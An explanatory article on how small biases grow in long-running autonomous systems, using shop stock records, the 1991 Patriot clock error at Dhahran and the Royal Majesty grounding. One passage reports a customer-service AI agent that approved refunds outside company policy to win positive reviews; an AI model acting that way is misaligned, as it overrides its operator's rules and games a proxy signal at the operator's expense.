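# How small errors accumulate in autonomous systems that run continuously

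## How a small error becomes a large one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without waiting for a person to approve each action. Examples include autopilots, programs that reorder stock, and AI agents (language models that act over many steps by calling tools and reading the results). Most of these systems act on a stored picture of the world, which they update as data arrives, rather than examining the world afresh each time. If the picture is slightly wrong, the actions will be too, and in a system that runs for months, a small error has a long time to grow.

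Automatic reordering in a shop is an everyday example. The computer starts from a known number of cans of soup, adds each delivery, subtracts each sale at the till, and orders more when the total falls to a fixed level, without anyone counting the shelf. But if a shoplifter takes a can, or an employee throws one away without logging it, the can stays in the record. After enough such losses, the shelf is empty while the recorded total is still above the reorder level, so the computer orders nothing. An empty shelf produces no sales to lower the total, so it stays empty until a person intervenes.

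Kang and Gershwin (2004) modelled this failure in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* after their work with large retailers at MIT showed, to their surprise, that shops are not very good at knowing what they have in stock. At one unnamed global retailer, the computer record matched the shelf exactly for only 51% of product lines in the average store. About one record in four was off by six items or more. Even the best store had only 70 to 75% of its records exactly right.

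A system's *belief* is whatever it has stored and acts on as true. In the shop, that is the number of cans; in other systems, it might be a position or a delivery date. The term does not imply consciousness. The *belief gap* is the difference between the belief and the actual state of the world at the same moment. *Inventory Systems with Record Inaccuracy* (Chehrazi, 2025) treats the actual stock and the record as separate processes. Demand changes both, while unseen loss changes the stock and transaction errors change the record.

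The soup shop has suffered a *silent failure*, a fault after which a system keeps producing normal-looking output and raises no effective alarm. A *control check* is any test, alarm, comparison or review meant to detect a fault or limit its damage. The yearly stock count is a control check. It is also an *independent check*, meaning that its information does not come from the source it is checking, because a person counts the cans on the shelf. Adding up the same till receipts again would be a control check but not an independent one, and it would miss every stolen can.

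### Three kinds of growth

How fast does the gap widen? Kang and Gershwin write one equation for the record and another for the shelf. Each day the record changes by deliveries minus sales. The shelf changes by deliveries minus sales minus whatever vanished unseen. Subtract the second equation from the first, and deliveries and sales cancel:

next gap = current gap + today's unseen loss

This is a special case of a more general rule,

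$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b$

where $e_n$ is the error after $n$ steps, $b$ is the new error that each step adds, and $a$ is the *feedback factor*, the share of the existing error that carries over into the next step. In the shop, $a=1$: a can that was missing yesterday is still missing today, and counts for exactly as much.

Small changes in $a$ have a large effect on the error. If the error starts at zero and every step adds one unit ($b=1$), the rule gives the following results.

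| Steps | Error if a = 0.9 | Error if a = 1 | Error if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 2,610 |

A feedback factor $a$ of 0.9 could describe a shop that loses one unit of stock a day and whose staff recount a random tenth of the shelves every night, correcting the record there. On average, each recount leaves nine tenths of the total gap between recorded and actual stock. The gap levels off at 10 units, when the nightly recount removes one unit and the day's losses add one. In general, if each step adds an error of $b$ and $a$ is below 1, the total error levels off at $b/(1-a)$. With $a=1$, the error grows linearly without limit. With $a=1.05$, it grows like the debt of someone who is charged 5% interest per period and borrows one more unit each period.

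Only that last process compounds in the strict sense, where existing error produces further error. People often use "compound" for errors that merely add up, but by step 100 compounding gives a total error of 2,610, compared with 100 from simple addition.

In the row for ten steps, though, the three values are 6.5, 10 and 12.6. With any realistic amount of noise, the processes would be hard to tell apart in a ten-step trial.

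The feedback factor $a$ also determines what happens to the error after someone repairs the original fault. Suppose an engineer brings $b$ down to zero at step 100. With $a=0.9$, the remaining error is almost gone fifty steps later. With $a=1$, it stays at 100 indefinitely, just as a stock record stays wrong after the shoplifter is arrested. With $a=1.05$, it keeps doubling about every 14 steps even though the original fault is gone. So when $a$ is 1 or more, someone has to correct the accumulated error as well as fix its cause.

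In real systems, $a$ and $b$ are not constant. In Kang and Gershwin's equations, the unseen loss can never exceed what is on the shelf, so when the shelf is empty, $b$ drops to zero and the gap stops widening. The shop is doing worst at that point, because it is turning away every customer who wants soup, so the harm from an error does not always grow in step with its size.

### Bias and random error

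So far, each new error has been in the same direction. This kind of error is called a *bias*, and repeated biases add up. *Random errors* vary in direction, so they partly cancel. If nothing corrects the errors ($a=1$), the total bias after $n$ steps is proportional to $n$, while the typical total of the random errors is proportional only to $\sqrt{n}$.

If a coin toss decides whether each of $n$ steps adds $+1$ or $-1$, the total averages zero over many runs, but a single run will probably end some distance from zero. The average square of the total gives the typical distance. Each step contributes 1 to the square, and the products of different steps average zero because two independent tosses agree as often as they disagree. The average square is therefore $n$, and the typical distance from zero is $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 steps, that distance is 10, whereas a bias of the same size per step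 would have reached 100. After 10,000 steps, the distances are 100 and 10,000.

A bias can therefore start much smaller than the random error and still overtake it. If each step adds a random error of size 1 and a bias of 0.1, then after 25 steps the random part is typically about 5 and the bias is 2.5, so an observer would reasonably attribute the total to noise. The two parts are typically about equal at 100 steps, and by 10,000 steps the bias is about ten times as large as the random part.

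Some errors in a shop's stock records can go in either direction. If a customer buys two flavours of soup at the same price, a hurried cashier may scan one can twice, which leaves one flavour's record too low and the other's too high. Misplaced goods and wrong labels can also cause errors in either direction. But Kang and Gershwin point out that unseen loss always leaves the record higher than the actual stock. They suggest that if a record persistently overstates the stock, unseen loss is probably the main problem.

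The retailer's own data fits that. Together with a manufacturer it picked the manufacturer's best-selling product, set the records in dozens of stores to match the shelves exactly, and sent observers to count the stock every week. After eight weeks the shelves held less than the records showed, and the correction came to 5% of sales on average. Purely random errors should mostly have cancelled over dozens of stores. (A best-seller may well attract more thieves than the average product. A survey of 200 European companies, which Kang and Gershwin cite, put the losses that retailers could not explain at about 1% of sales.)

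One can subtract a bias of known size. One remedy in the paper is to lower the stock record every day by the average daily loss. Actual losses still vary from day to day, so a random error remains. If losses average 0.1 items a day and occur independently, the uncorrected record would be about 36 items too high after a year, while the corrected one would typically be off by about 6. This works only while the estimated average is right. If theft raises the average loss to 0.15 items a day and nobody changes the correction, a bias of 0.05 items a day remains, which adds up to about 18 items over a year.

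### How large an error is, and how likely

The recurrence describes how large an error gets, not whether one has occurred. Discussions of AI agents often confuse these two questions.

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The chance is about one half for 69 steps and below 1% for 500. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time instead, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000.

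None of this measures how serious the errors are. A 100-step run with 99% accuracy per step contains one error on average, which might be a misspelt label or a payment to the wrong account. If later steps tend to correct earlier ones ($a$ below 1), the error may have faded by the end. Most ships reach their destination even though their estimated position is never exactly right, which the strict standard would count as an error at every step.

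The 37% also depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent, which experimenters have since tested. If one run in a hundred got every step wrong and the other ninety-nine got every step right, reliability per step would still be 99%, but 99% of the runs would be free of error. Real errors presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the 37% is best read as a consequence of the assumption, not a measurement.

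### Why running time matters

Kang and Gershwin's simulation shows how long a small bias can go without doing visible harm. Customers in the simulated shop want an average of 10 items a day. The computer orders 50 items whenever the stock, including anything already on its way, falls to 41, and the supplier delivers them three days later. Of those 41 items, 30 cover expected sales during the three-day wait, and the other 11 are safety stock against unusually busy days. If nothing goes missing, the shop fails to meet only 0.5% of demand over a year.

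If a tenth of an item disappears each day, equal to 1% of demand, the shop fails to meet 17% of demand, averaged over 500 simulated years. That is around 620 lost sales a year from at most about 37 missing items. The paper gives a general range of ten to twenty lost sales per stolen item. When the loss rises to 2.4% of demand, the shop fails to meet more than half of demand.

For the first few months, almost nothing happens. After thirty days the record is about 3 items too high, and the safety stock absorbs that easily. The paper derives an approximation for the day on which the shelf first runs empty, in a simplified version of the model with steady demand and steady loss:

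$t_1 \approx \dfrac{R - wL}{v} + \dfrac{Q}{w+v}$

Here $R$ is the reorder level, $w$ the daily demand, $L$ the delivery time, $v$ the daily loss and $Q$ the order size. The first term is the safety stock divided by the rate of loss. With the numbers above, it is $11/0.1$, or 110 days, and the second term adds about 5 more. A three-month trial would therefore end too early to show the problem. The steady version of the model also closely reproduces the simulated lost sales, so the empty shelves are not due to bad luck.

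After the first empty shelf, the shop occasionally misses part of a day's sales, and later it misses whole days. If losses run a little above 1%, the shop reaches the last stage within a year. Kang and Gershwin call this stage a replenishment freeze, in which the record stays permanently above the reorder level and the orders stop.

A shop with faster deliveries does worse. If stock arrives as soon as it is ordered, the shop can run with hardly any safety stock, which is fine as long as the record is right. But with the same 1% loss, such a shop fails to meet three quarters of demand. Its orders stop after 95 days on average, compared with 225 days when delivery takes one day and 349 when it takes two. The slower shops last longer because they hold more safety stock, even though that stock was not meant to cover theft.

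The *detection delay* is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. When $a=1$, the gap at discovery is the rate of new error multiplied by the delay. The harm can grow faster than the gap. If each day's damage is proportional to that day's gap, the total damage grows with the square of the delay, so finding a fault in half the time avoids three quarters of the damage. A buffer such as safety stock makes the relationship more abrupt, because finding the fault early enough avoids practically all the damage. In the simulated shop, an accurate monthly count would reveal a gap of about 3 items and reset it to zero, and customers would notice nothing.

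Kang and Gershwin also test a check that takes less work. In their model, the chance that no customer wants the product on a given day is less than one in a million, so a day without a sale is very strong evidence that the shelf is empty, even if the record shows stock. The manager can then set the record to zero without counting anything, and the orders start again. But this check cannot detect the error until the shelf is empty, and by then the gap between the record and the actual stock has been growing for months.

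### "Silent failure at scale"

In 2026 business executives began to describe AI agents in similar terms. Noe Ramos, vice-president of AI operations at the software company Agiloft, spoke of "silent failure at scale" in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. She said small, undramatic errors can accumulate into losses, compliance breaches and a loss of trust, sometimes without the organisation realising. The Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV relayed CNBC's report, and CheeLinks' *small AI errors can multiply sliently and rapidly*, an entry in a web directory, credits the original to Barbara Booth and dates it 1 March 2026.

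John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the IT services company CBTS, describes a drinks manufacturer that put new holiday labels on its cans. Its AI system failed to recognise the labels, treated them as a sign of an error, and kept triggering new production orders, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. If his account is accurate, the error accumulated but did not compound, since each misreading led to another batch and nothing suggests that the batches grew. A modest bias and a long enough delay in correcting it would be enough to produce a surplus like this.

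Another anecdote in the same report looks more like true feedback. IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds outside company policy. Such refunds had brought in positive reviews, and the agent was now trying to get more of them instead of following the policy. Each error helped cause the next, at least for a while.

These anecdotes come from industry executives, some of whom work for companies that sell software or services to the firms they are warning. The manufacturer in Bruggeman's story is unnamed, and Știrile ProTV does not report the plant's normal output, so hundreds of thousands of cans could be a morning's production or a month's. The stories are decent evidence that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often, because nobody gives a rate.

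Ramos recommends that people watch for trends and anomalies instead of reviewing every output. Her advice follows from the arithmetic. When a system has a small bias, any single output may pass inspection, and the bias becomes visible only in the running total.

In September 2025, Starbucks began a national rollout of an app from the startup NomadGo that used a tablet's camera and depth sensor to count milk and syrups. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, puts the number of stores at 11,300. Starbucks' technology chief, quoted in Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Starbucks Adds AI-Powered Automated Counting*, said cafés with the app were counting stock eight times more often than before. More frequent counts should reveal a stolen carton sooner, but they help much less when the camera mistakes one kind of milk for another, because if the mistake is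 consistent, every count repeats it.

By February 2026, Reuters was reporting that the app often miscounted, mislabelled or missed items and mixed up similar-looking milks (IBTimes UK, *Starbucks AI Inventory Tool Gets Booted After Struggling To Tell Oat Milk*). Starbucks confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had dropped the app after nine months, and described this as an operational decision to use a single method of counting. The errors were noticeable because the person holding the tablet was standing in front of the shelf and could see the milk. Automatic restock orders had also been promised but were not yet available when the rollout began, so at that stage a wrong count did not by itself cause a wrong order.

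## The Patriot battery at Dhahran: a clock error that grew with running time

On the evening of 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Scud (a short-range ballistic missile) towards Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The crew of Alpha Battery, an American air-defence unit guarding the air base there, had only a screen to go by. The screen showed no target, and the battery never fired. The Scud hit a converted warehouse where American soldiers were living, killing 28 and wounding about 100.

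A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers. The computer at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, a timing error had grown over those hours until the radar was searching for the incoming missile in the wrong place.

### Where the radar looked

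A Patriot radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next from the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The radar then processes only the signals from a limited area around the predicted position, called the *range gate*. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it; otherwise, it discards the detection as a false alarm.

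Patriot crews needed a filter of this kind. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how the radars processed stray signals from surveillance aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars. But when the prediction is wrong, the filter treats a real missile as a stray signal. An empty range gate was an ordinary result, so the system gave no sign that it had failed.

The crew did have a warning from outside. A unit further forward had tracked the Scud as it flew past, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student seminar paper (Saǧlam, 2016). *Patriot info*, an online summary of an article in Aviation Week (Orr, 1991), adds that the warning reached the crew by voice and data link. This independent warning was correct, but the crew had nothing to engage because no target appeared on their display.

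### A tenth of a second in binary

The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. After 100 hours, the count was exactly 3,600,000. The error arose when the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds.

In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. It begins 0.000110011001100 and repeats 1100 for ever. The computer's registers (the small, fast stores in which it does arithmetic) held only 24 bits, so the software kept the first 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest. The amount lost by cutting a number short is called a *truncation error*. Truncating a positive number always makes the stored value too small, so the error is a bias.

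The missing digits are worth about 0.000000095, so each tick of the clock came out short by that fraction of a second. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, multiplies this by the number of ticks in 100 hours:

$0.000000095 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \approx 0.34$ seconds

A wristwatch this accurate would lose one second every twelve days, but a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds. GAO's table shows how the error and the resulting shift of the range gate grew with running time. The last column here gives each shift as a percentage of the gate, scaled from the 20% measured after eight hours.

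| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times that limit. (The metres in the table imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second, while GAO's text gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed the final shift is about 575 metres, which is still far outside the gate.)

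Rounding the stored value to the nearest binary digit instead of truncating it would have reduced the error, but not enough to keep Alpha Battery within the 50% limit. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023), a blogger's solutions to textbook exercises, shows that the error after 100 hours would have been about 0.086 seconds, a quarter of the actual figure. By the table's method, the battery would have reached the limit after 80 hours instead of 20.

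The error grew as if the recurrence had a feedback factor of 1 and a tiny bias at every tick. Unlike the soup shop's computer, however, the Patriot stored an exact count and used a faulty conversion to recalculate the time from it whenever needed. Correcting the conversion would therefore have immediately removed all the error that had built up over the previous 100 hours.

Army investigators eventually settled on the timing fault as the most likely cause of the deaths but thought that nobody would ever know for sure, according to an Associated Press report in The Seattle Times, *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). The battery had recorded no data that could settle the question. The military had first said that the Scud broke up in flight and no Patriot was needed, as Deseret News' *Scud Kills 28 American GIs, Wounds 100* reported at the time. In June 1991, a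 retired officer from the Patriot project blamed an unusually fast Scud that had exceeded limits in the software, according to Orr's summary.

GAO's staff later examined the program's instructions, checked the key calculations and took part in a simulation, and they reported the cause without that reservation. The fault in the code is well established. Its role that evening is inferred, but the inference is strong because a battery with a shift of 250% should have been unable to track any Scud.

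### Why the error did not cancel

GAO's explanation is incomplete, however. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short article by a computer scientist, points out that tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses. The time since the computer started should not matter. Suppose the pulses arrive at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the software converts both with the same truncated value of 0.1. Each time then comes out too small by the same fraction, $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, or about one millionth. The calculated interval is

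$(1-\varepsilon)\,t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)\,t_1 = (1-\varepsilon)(t_2 - t_1)$

so the interval is also wrong by only one millionth. If the pulses are one second apart, the error is about a microsecond, during which a Scud moves about two millimetres. That holds whether the battery has been on for an hour or a month. Both readings are wrong by a third of a second after 100 hours, but subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error.

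Skeel made further inquiries and learned that the Army had modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the new routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way. Treating the new conversion as exact, the interval becomes

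$t_2 - (1-\varepsilon)\,t_1 = (t_2 - t_1) + \varepsilon\,t_1$

The extra term, $\varepsilon\,t_1$, is the clock's entire accumulated error. After 100 hours it made the interval 0.3433 seconds too long.

If Skeel is right, the battery failed because the Army had made part of its program more accurate. The errors would have cancelled if the program had used the old conversion everywhere, and would have been almost zero if it had used the new one throughout. Testing the new routine by itself would have revealed no fault in it.

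Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention two conversions in its report, even though its staff studied the relevant programs. But GAO says the shift grew in direct proportion to running time, and recordings from Israel showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. Neither would be possible if the errors had cancelled, and a partial update would stop them from cancelling. Skeel's account is therefore probably right in outline, though he is the only source for the detail about half a dozen places.

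Saǧlam treats the incomplete update as part of the attempt to fix the range-gate problem. But that fix had not reached Dhahran by the night of the attack, so if mismatched conversions caused the failure there, they must have come from an earlier modification. Such an oversight is easy to believe given the pace of wartime work. Saǧlam cites the commander of the American Patriot crews in Israel, who said his side had made changes in two weeks that would normally have taken two years.

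Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, discusses the software engineer Martyn Thomas's question of why the calculation involved the time since start-up at all. If the program had measured time from the start of the current radar scan, the numbers would have stayed small and the truncated 0.1 would have done no harm. A suitable representation of the number would also have prevented the failure, even with time since start-up. Ladkin finds nothing in the causal analysis to show which of these two omissions was more important.

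### A warning without a number

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected each battery to move after only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, the Army put its batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles more than twice as fast.

Hardly anyone measured how the system performed under these conditions. It had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders in Saudi Arabia decided against portable ones because they feared one might shut the system down. (Saǧlam reports that a malfunction had occurred after one was connected.) Israeli commanders did use recorders. On 11 February 1991 their data reached the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Alabama that maintained the software, and showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

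Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, and on 16 February they released a version of the software that compensated for it. But they never used the Israeli figures to calculate a safe limit on running time for every crew. If the shift is 20% after eight hours and grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50% after 20 hours.

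On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not specify how long a run that meant. Officials told GAO they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they thought more detailed guidance was unnecessary. They had already dismissed the Israeli case as atypical because of the same assumption, and nobody seems to have asked the crews how long they were running their systems.

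The Associated Press report, which appeared six months before GAO's, says that technicians sent no alerts to the field because they considered the problem minor. GAO's account is more convincing because it dates the message and describes its contents. Still, the warning gave no time limit and no instruction to restart, so a crew that received it was not much better off than one that received nothing. An Army programme-office report, which the Associated Press also quotes, says the software change received no special significance because nobody had seen related tracking problems before. But no recorders were running in Saudi Arabia, so the lack of earlier reports was poor evidence that the batteries there were tracking properly.

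The new software was sent on cassettes, which left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day. According to Saǧlam, they did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack and ten days after the software's release. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The fault had been detected two weeks before the Scud fell, and the remaining delay was in repairing it or issuing an instruction.

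### Ninety seconds every few hours

The crew could have removed the danger without new software by turning the Patriot off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets its clock to zero. The timing error is proportional to the clock reading, so it also returns to zero.

With regular restarts, the error rises steadily, drops to zero at each restart and rises again, so its maximum depends only on the interval between restarts. The range gate shifts by about 7 metres for each hour of running, so restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift below about 55 metres. Each restart would have taken at most 90 seconds, or 0.3% of the eight hours. Restarting every four hours would have halved the largest shift and doubled the time lost.

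GAO recommends restarting every few hours. Saǧlam suggests that the computer could force a restart after 15 hours, with two hours' warning so the crew could choose a better moment, but points out that the shift would be about 37.5% by then. If a shift of that size made interception less likely, the interval would have to be shorter. Neighbouring batteries could also take turns restarting, so that only one was off at any time.

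Patriot crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours of operation, according to the Associated Press report. They didn't know why this mattered, but it kept the error small, which probably also helped to hide the fault. Alpha Battery lost that protection when it left its computer on. Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the Army Staff director, wrote afterwards that a restart would have reduced the chance of the faulty calculation. By GAO's figures, restarting at any point in the last 20 hours or so before the attack would have kept the range gate's shift under the 50% limit.

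But restarting doesn't fix the cause. The error immediately starts growing again at the same rate, and a crew that goes a day without restarting exceeds the 20-hour limit. Because the shift is proportional to the target's speed, that limit would drop to 10 hours against a missile twice as fast.

Restarting also works only if the error is stored only in memory that the restart clears. In the soup shop, the computer would reload the same wrong stock record, so an employee would still have to count the cans. The Patriot crew didn't need to measure anything, because the time since start-up is zero when the system starts.

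The software that reached Dhahran on 26 February compensated for the inaccurate time calculation. Installing any new version required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours, far longer than a restart took. The Patriot Project Office later ran an endurance test to find out whether long running times caused other problems.

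## The Royal Majesty: a lost satellite signal and a check that compared an estimate with itself

Four years after the attack at Dhahran, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground because of another error that grew steadily with running time. Unlike the Patriot battery, the ship had an alarm for position errors. The alarm worked as designed but never sounded, because the two positions it compared contained the same error.

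The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather, it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, a sandbank about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers thought they were in a shipping lane 17 nautical miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but repairing the hull cost about $2 million, and the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, lost an estimated $5 million in revenue.

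### The signal fails

The ship normally took its position from a Raytheon GPS receiver accurate to within 100 metres. The receiver sent the position to an autopilot, the STN Atlas NACOS 25, which steered the ship along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and reported in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the cable to the GPS antenna had pulled out of its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and had been painted over at least twice. Investigators never established what broke the connection.

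The satellite signal failed at 12:52, about 52 minutes after the scheduled departure. It came back at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11. Later tests showed that one to three strands of the cable's outer shield were enough to keep the antenna working, which may explain why the signal returned briefly.

Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position by starting from the last known one and adding the movement implied by speed and heading. This method leaves out drift from wind and current unless someone allows for it. The wind that day blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimates that a wind of that strength could create a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in 24 hours. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides.

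This error was a bias, because the ship drifted in roughly the same direction each hour. Nothing corrected it, so the feedback factor was 1. The autopilot kept the calculated position on the programmed track while the ship itself moved farther west of it.

An automatic logger on the rear wall of the bridge recorded the fault as it happened. It took the ship's course and speed from the GPS receiver, and after the signal failed it printed a constant 12.7 knots and courses that alternated between 197° and 0°, while the ship was heading about 336°. Investigators later used these printouts to time the failure to the second, but nobody on board seems to have used them during the voyage.

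### Two manufacturers, two assumptions

Raytheon designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device. The GPS satellite network was not yet fully operational, so gaps in coverage were normal, and a receiver that continued by dead reckoning was more useful than one that went blank. In that mode, the screen showed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, for "solution", which meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position.

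The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver also sent the position to an autopilot, which had no access to the screen. The two devices communicated in NMEA 0183, an industry format for marine instruments. Each message begins with a code for the type of device sending it, and GP means a GPS receiver. A receiver with several modes could also identify the one in use, but the standard had no mode code for dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore had the receiver send the GP code in both modes and change a status marker from valid to invalid when it lost the satellite signal.

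STN Atlas's designers assumed that a device with the GP code would only send satellite positions. If the satellites failed, they expected the receiver to leave the position blank, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and the autopilot would have reacted to any of these. They did not program the autopilot to read the status marker. They had some grounds for this, since blank fields were the most common way to indicate missing data and most message types had no status marker.

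The equipment's history made a mismatch more likely. STN Atlas had programmed the autopilot to read a type of position message from an earlier version of the standard. The newer version recommended a different message for GPS, but it appeared only after the company had finished designing the radar that sent positions to the autopilot. The shipyard bought the autopilot in May 1988, but construction delays kept it in storage until 1992. During construction, STN Atlas heard that Loran-C, a navigation system using radio stations on land, would take over whenever GPS data was missing. Majesty Cruise Line instead configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, and STN Atlas said it was never told.

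The NTSB faults both manufacturers. It says that Raytheon should have given its receiver a different device code, the one for an integrated instrument, and that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot read the status marker, because the company claimed compatibility with the standard that included the marker. Raytheon could also have used a message type for dead-reckoned positions, which was already in the version of the standard that its receiver used.

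A worse fault would have been easier to notice. In tests after the accident, a short circuit in the antenna cable stopped all the receiver's output. STN Atlas said the autopilot would then have switched to its own dead reckoning and highlighted the change on every navigation and radar display. When the testers removed the speed and heading inputs as well as the satellite signal, the receiver repeated its last position, which should have set off the autopilot's alarm.

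### Why the alarm stayed silent

The autopilot continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared it with the position from the receiver. If the two differed by more than a set limit, 200 metres on this voyage, it sounded a loud alarm and displayed a warning. The receiver's position was normally a satellite measurement, but after 13:11 it was also an estimate, calculated from the same compass and speed log (the instrument that measures a ship's speed) as the autopilot's.

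The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent to shipping organisations two months after the accident, calls the two positions "virtually identical" and describes the result as a "silent" failure. In Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the former naval navigator Jim Austin likens the comparison to checking a position against its twin.

Giving each device its own compass and speed log would not have solved the problem. Neither device's calculation allowed for the sideways push of wind and current, so both would have missed most of the drift. Any disagreement between their results would have come from differences between the instruments.

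Another alarm measured the ship's distance from its programmed track. It also used the receiver's position, and the autopilot was steering to keep that position on the track, so the alarm had no deviation to detect.

How soon could a comparison with the true position have exposed the error? The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33.5 hours. If the drift was steady, its speed was

$\dfrac{17 \times 1852}{33.5 \times 3600} \approx 0.26$ metres per second

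and the gap would have passed 200 metres after about 770 seconds, or 13 minutes. The actual detection delay was the full 33.5 hours.

The calculation assumes that the ship had a second, working satellite receiver and that the autopilot compared the two receivers' positions. The existing alarm was poorly suited to slow drift because the autopilot restarted its own dead reckoning from each position it accepted. A sudden jump would exceed the limit, but a drift of 16 metres a minute would add very little between accepted positions.

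Two sightings support the assumption of steady drift, at least for the second day. At about 19:20 on 10 June, the ship passed a buoy 15 miles from the one its officers expected. Steady drift would have produced a 15.4-mile error by then. At 20:42, a fishing boat's crew radioed about a cruise ship in the wrong place, which the NTSB puts about 16 miles west of the shipping lanes. Steady drift gives 16.1 miles. The drift may have been slower at first, but the NTSB's 0.32-knot current alone would have produced a 200-metre gap in about 20 minutes.

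The ship already had a working Loran-C receiver. A 200-metre limit would have caused constant false alarms with Loran-C, because the navigator expected its position to differ from the GPS position by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda and by about 500 metres near the American coast. With a two-mile limit, the alarm would have sounded after two to six hours of drift, depending on the size and direction of the normal disagreement, which would have left more than a day to correct the course.

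### Prediction and measurement

*State estimation* means calculating a system's current condition, such as a ship's position, from imperfect data. Between measurements, the system predicts its position by dead reckoning, and the uncertainty grows. When a measurement arrives, the system moves its estimate towards the measured value, which reduces the uncertainty.

A standard method for this, the Kalman filter, sets the size of the move by comparing how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. For a single coordinate, such as the ship's distance east or west of a line, the update is

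$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \dfrac{P}{P+R}$

where $x$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured position, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of the prediction and the measurement (the squares of their typical errors). The update reduces the variance of the estimate to $(1-K)P$. It then grows again until the next measurement.

Suppose an hour of dead reckoning has a typical error of 300 metres and GPS has a typical error of 100 metres. Then $P$ is 90,000, $R$ is 10,000 and $K$ is 0.9. If the GPS position is 940 metres west of the prediction, about an hour's drift on this voyage, the estimate moves 846 metres west and its typical error falls to about 95 metres. The update leaves a tenth of the prediction's error, so the feedback factor drops from 1 to $1-K$, or 0.1.

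The difference $z-x$ is called the *residual*. Dividing it by its expected typical size gives the normalised residual:

$\dfrac{z-x}{\sqrt{P+R}}$

In the example, this ratio is 940/316, or about 3. If the assumed variances were right and the errors were normally distributed, a residual this large in either direction would occur about once in 300 comparisons. An engineer would therefore suspect a fault, although the test cannot show whether the prediction or the measurement is wrong. Several large residuals in the same direction would suggest a bias.

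But if the "measurement" is a copy of the prediction, the residual is zero and the estimate does not move. The formula for the new variance does not include the residual, so the calculated uncertainty shrinks as if a real satellite position had arrived. With the numbers above, the filter's stated error would stay at about 95 metres while the actual error grew by 940 metres an hour to more than 31 kilometres. The Royal Majesty's alarm used a fixed limit, not a normalised residual, but the more refined test would also have missed the drift.

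The $\sqrt{P+R}$ in the test is correct only if the errors of the prediction and the measurement are independent. If two estimates have the same typical error $\sigma$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they typically differ by $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The table gives this difference for two positions that are each typically wrong by 1,000 metres.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical difference between the positions (metres) |
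|---|---|
| 0 | 1,414 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 447 |
| 0.99 | 141 |
| 1 | 0 |

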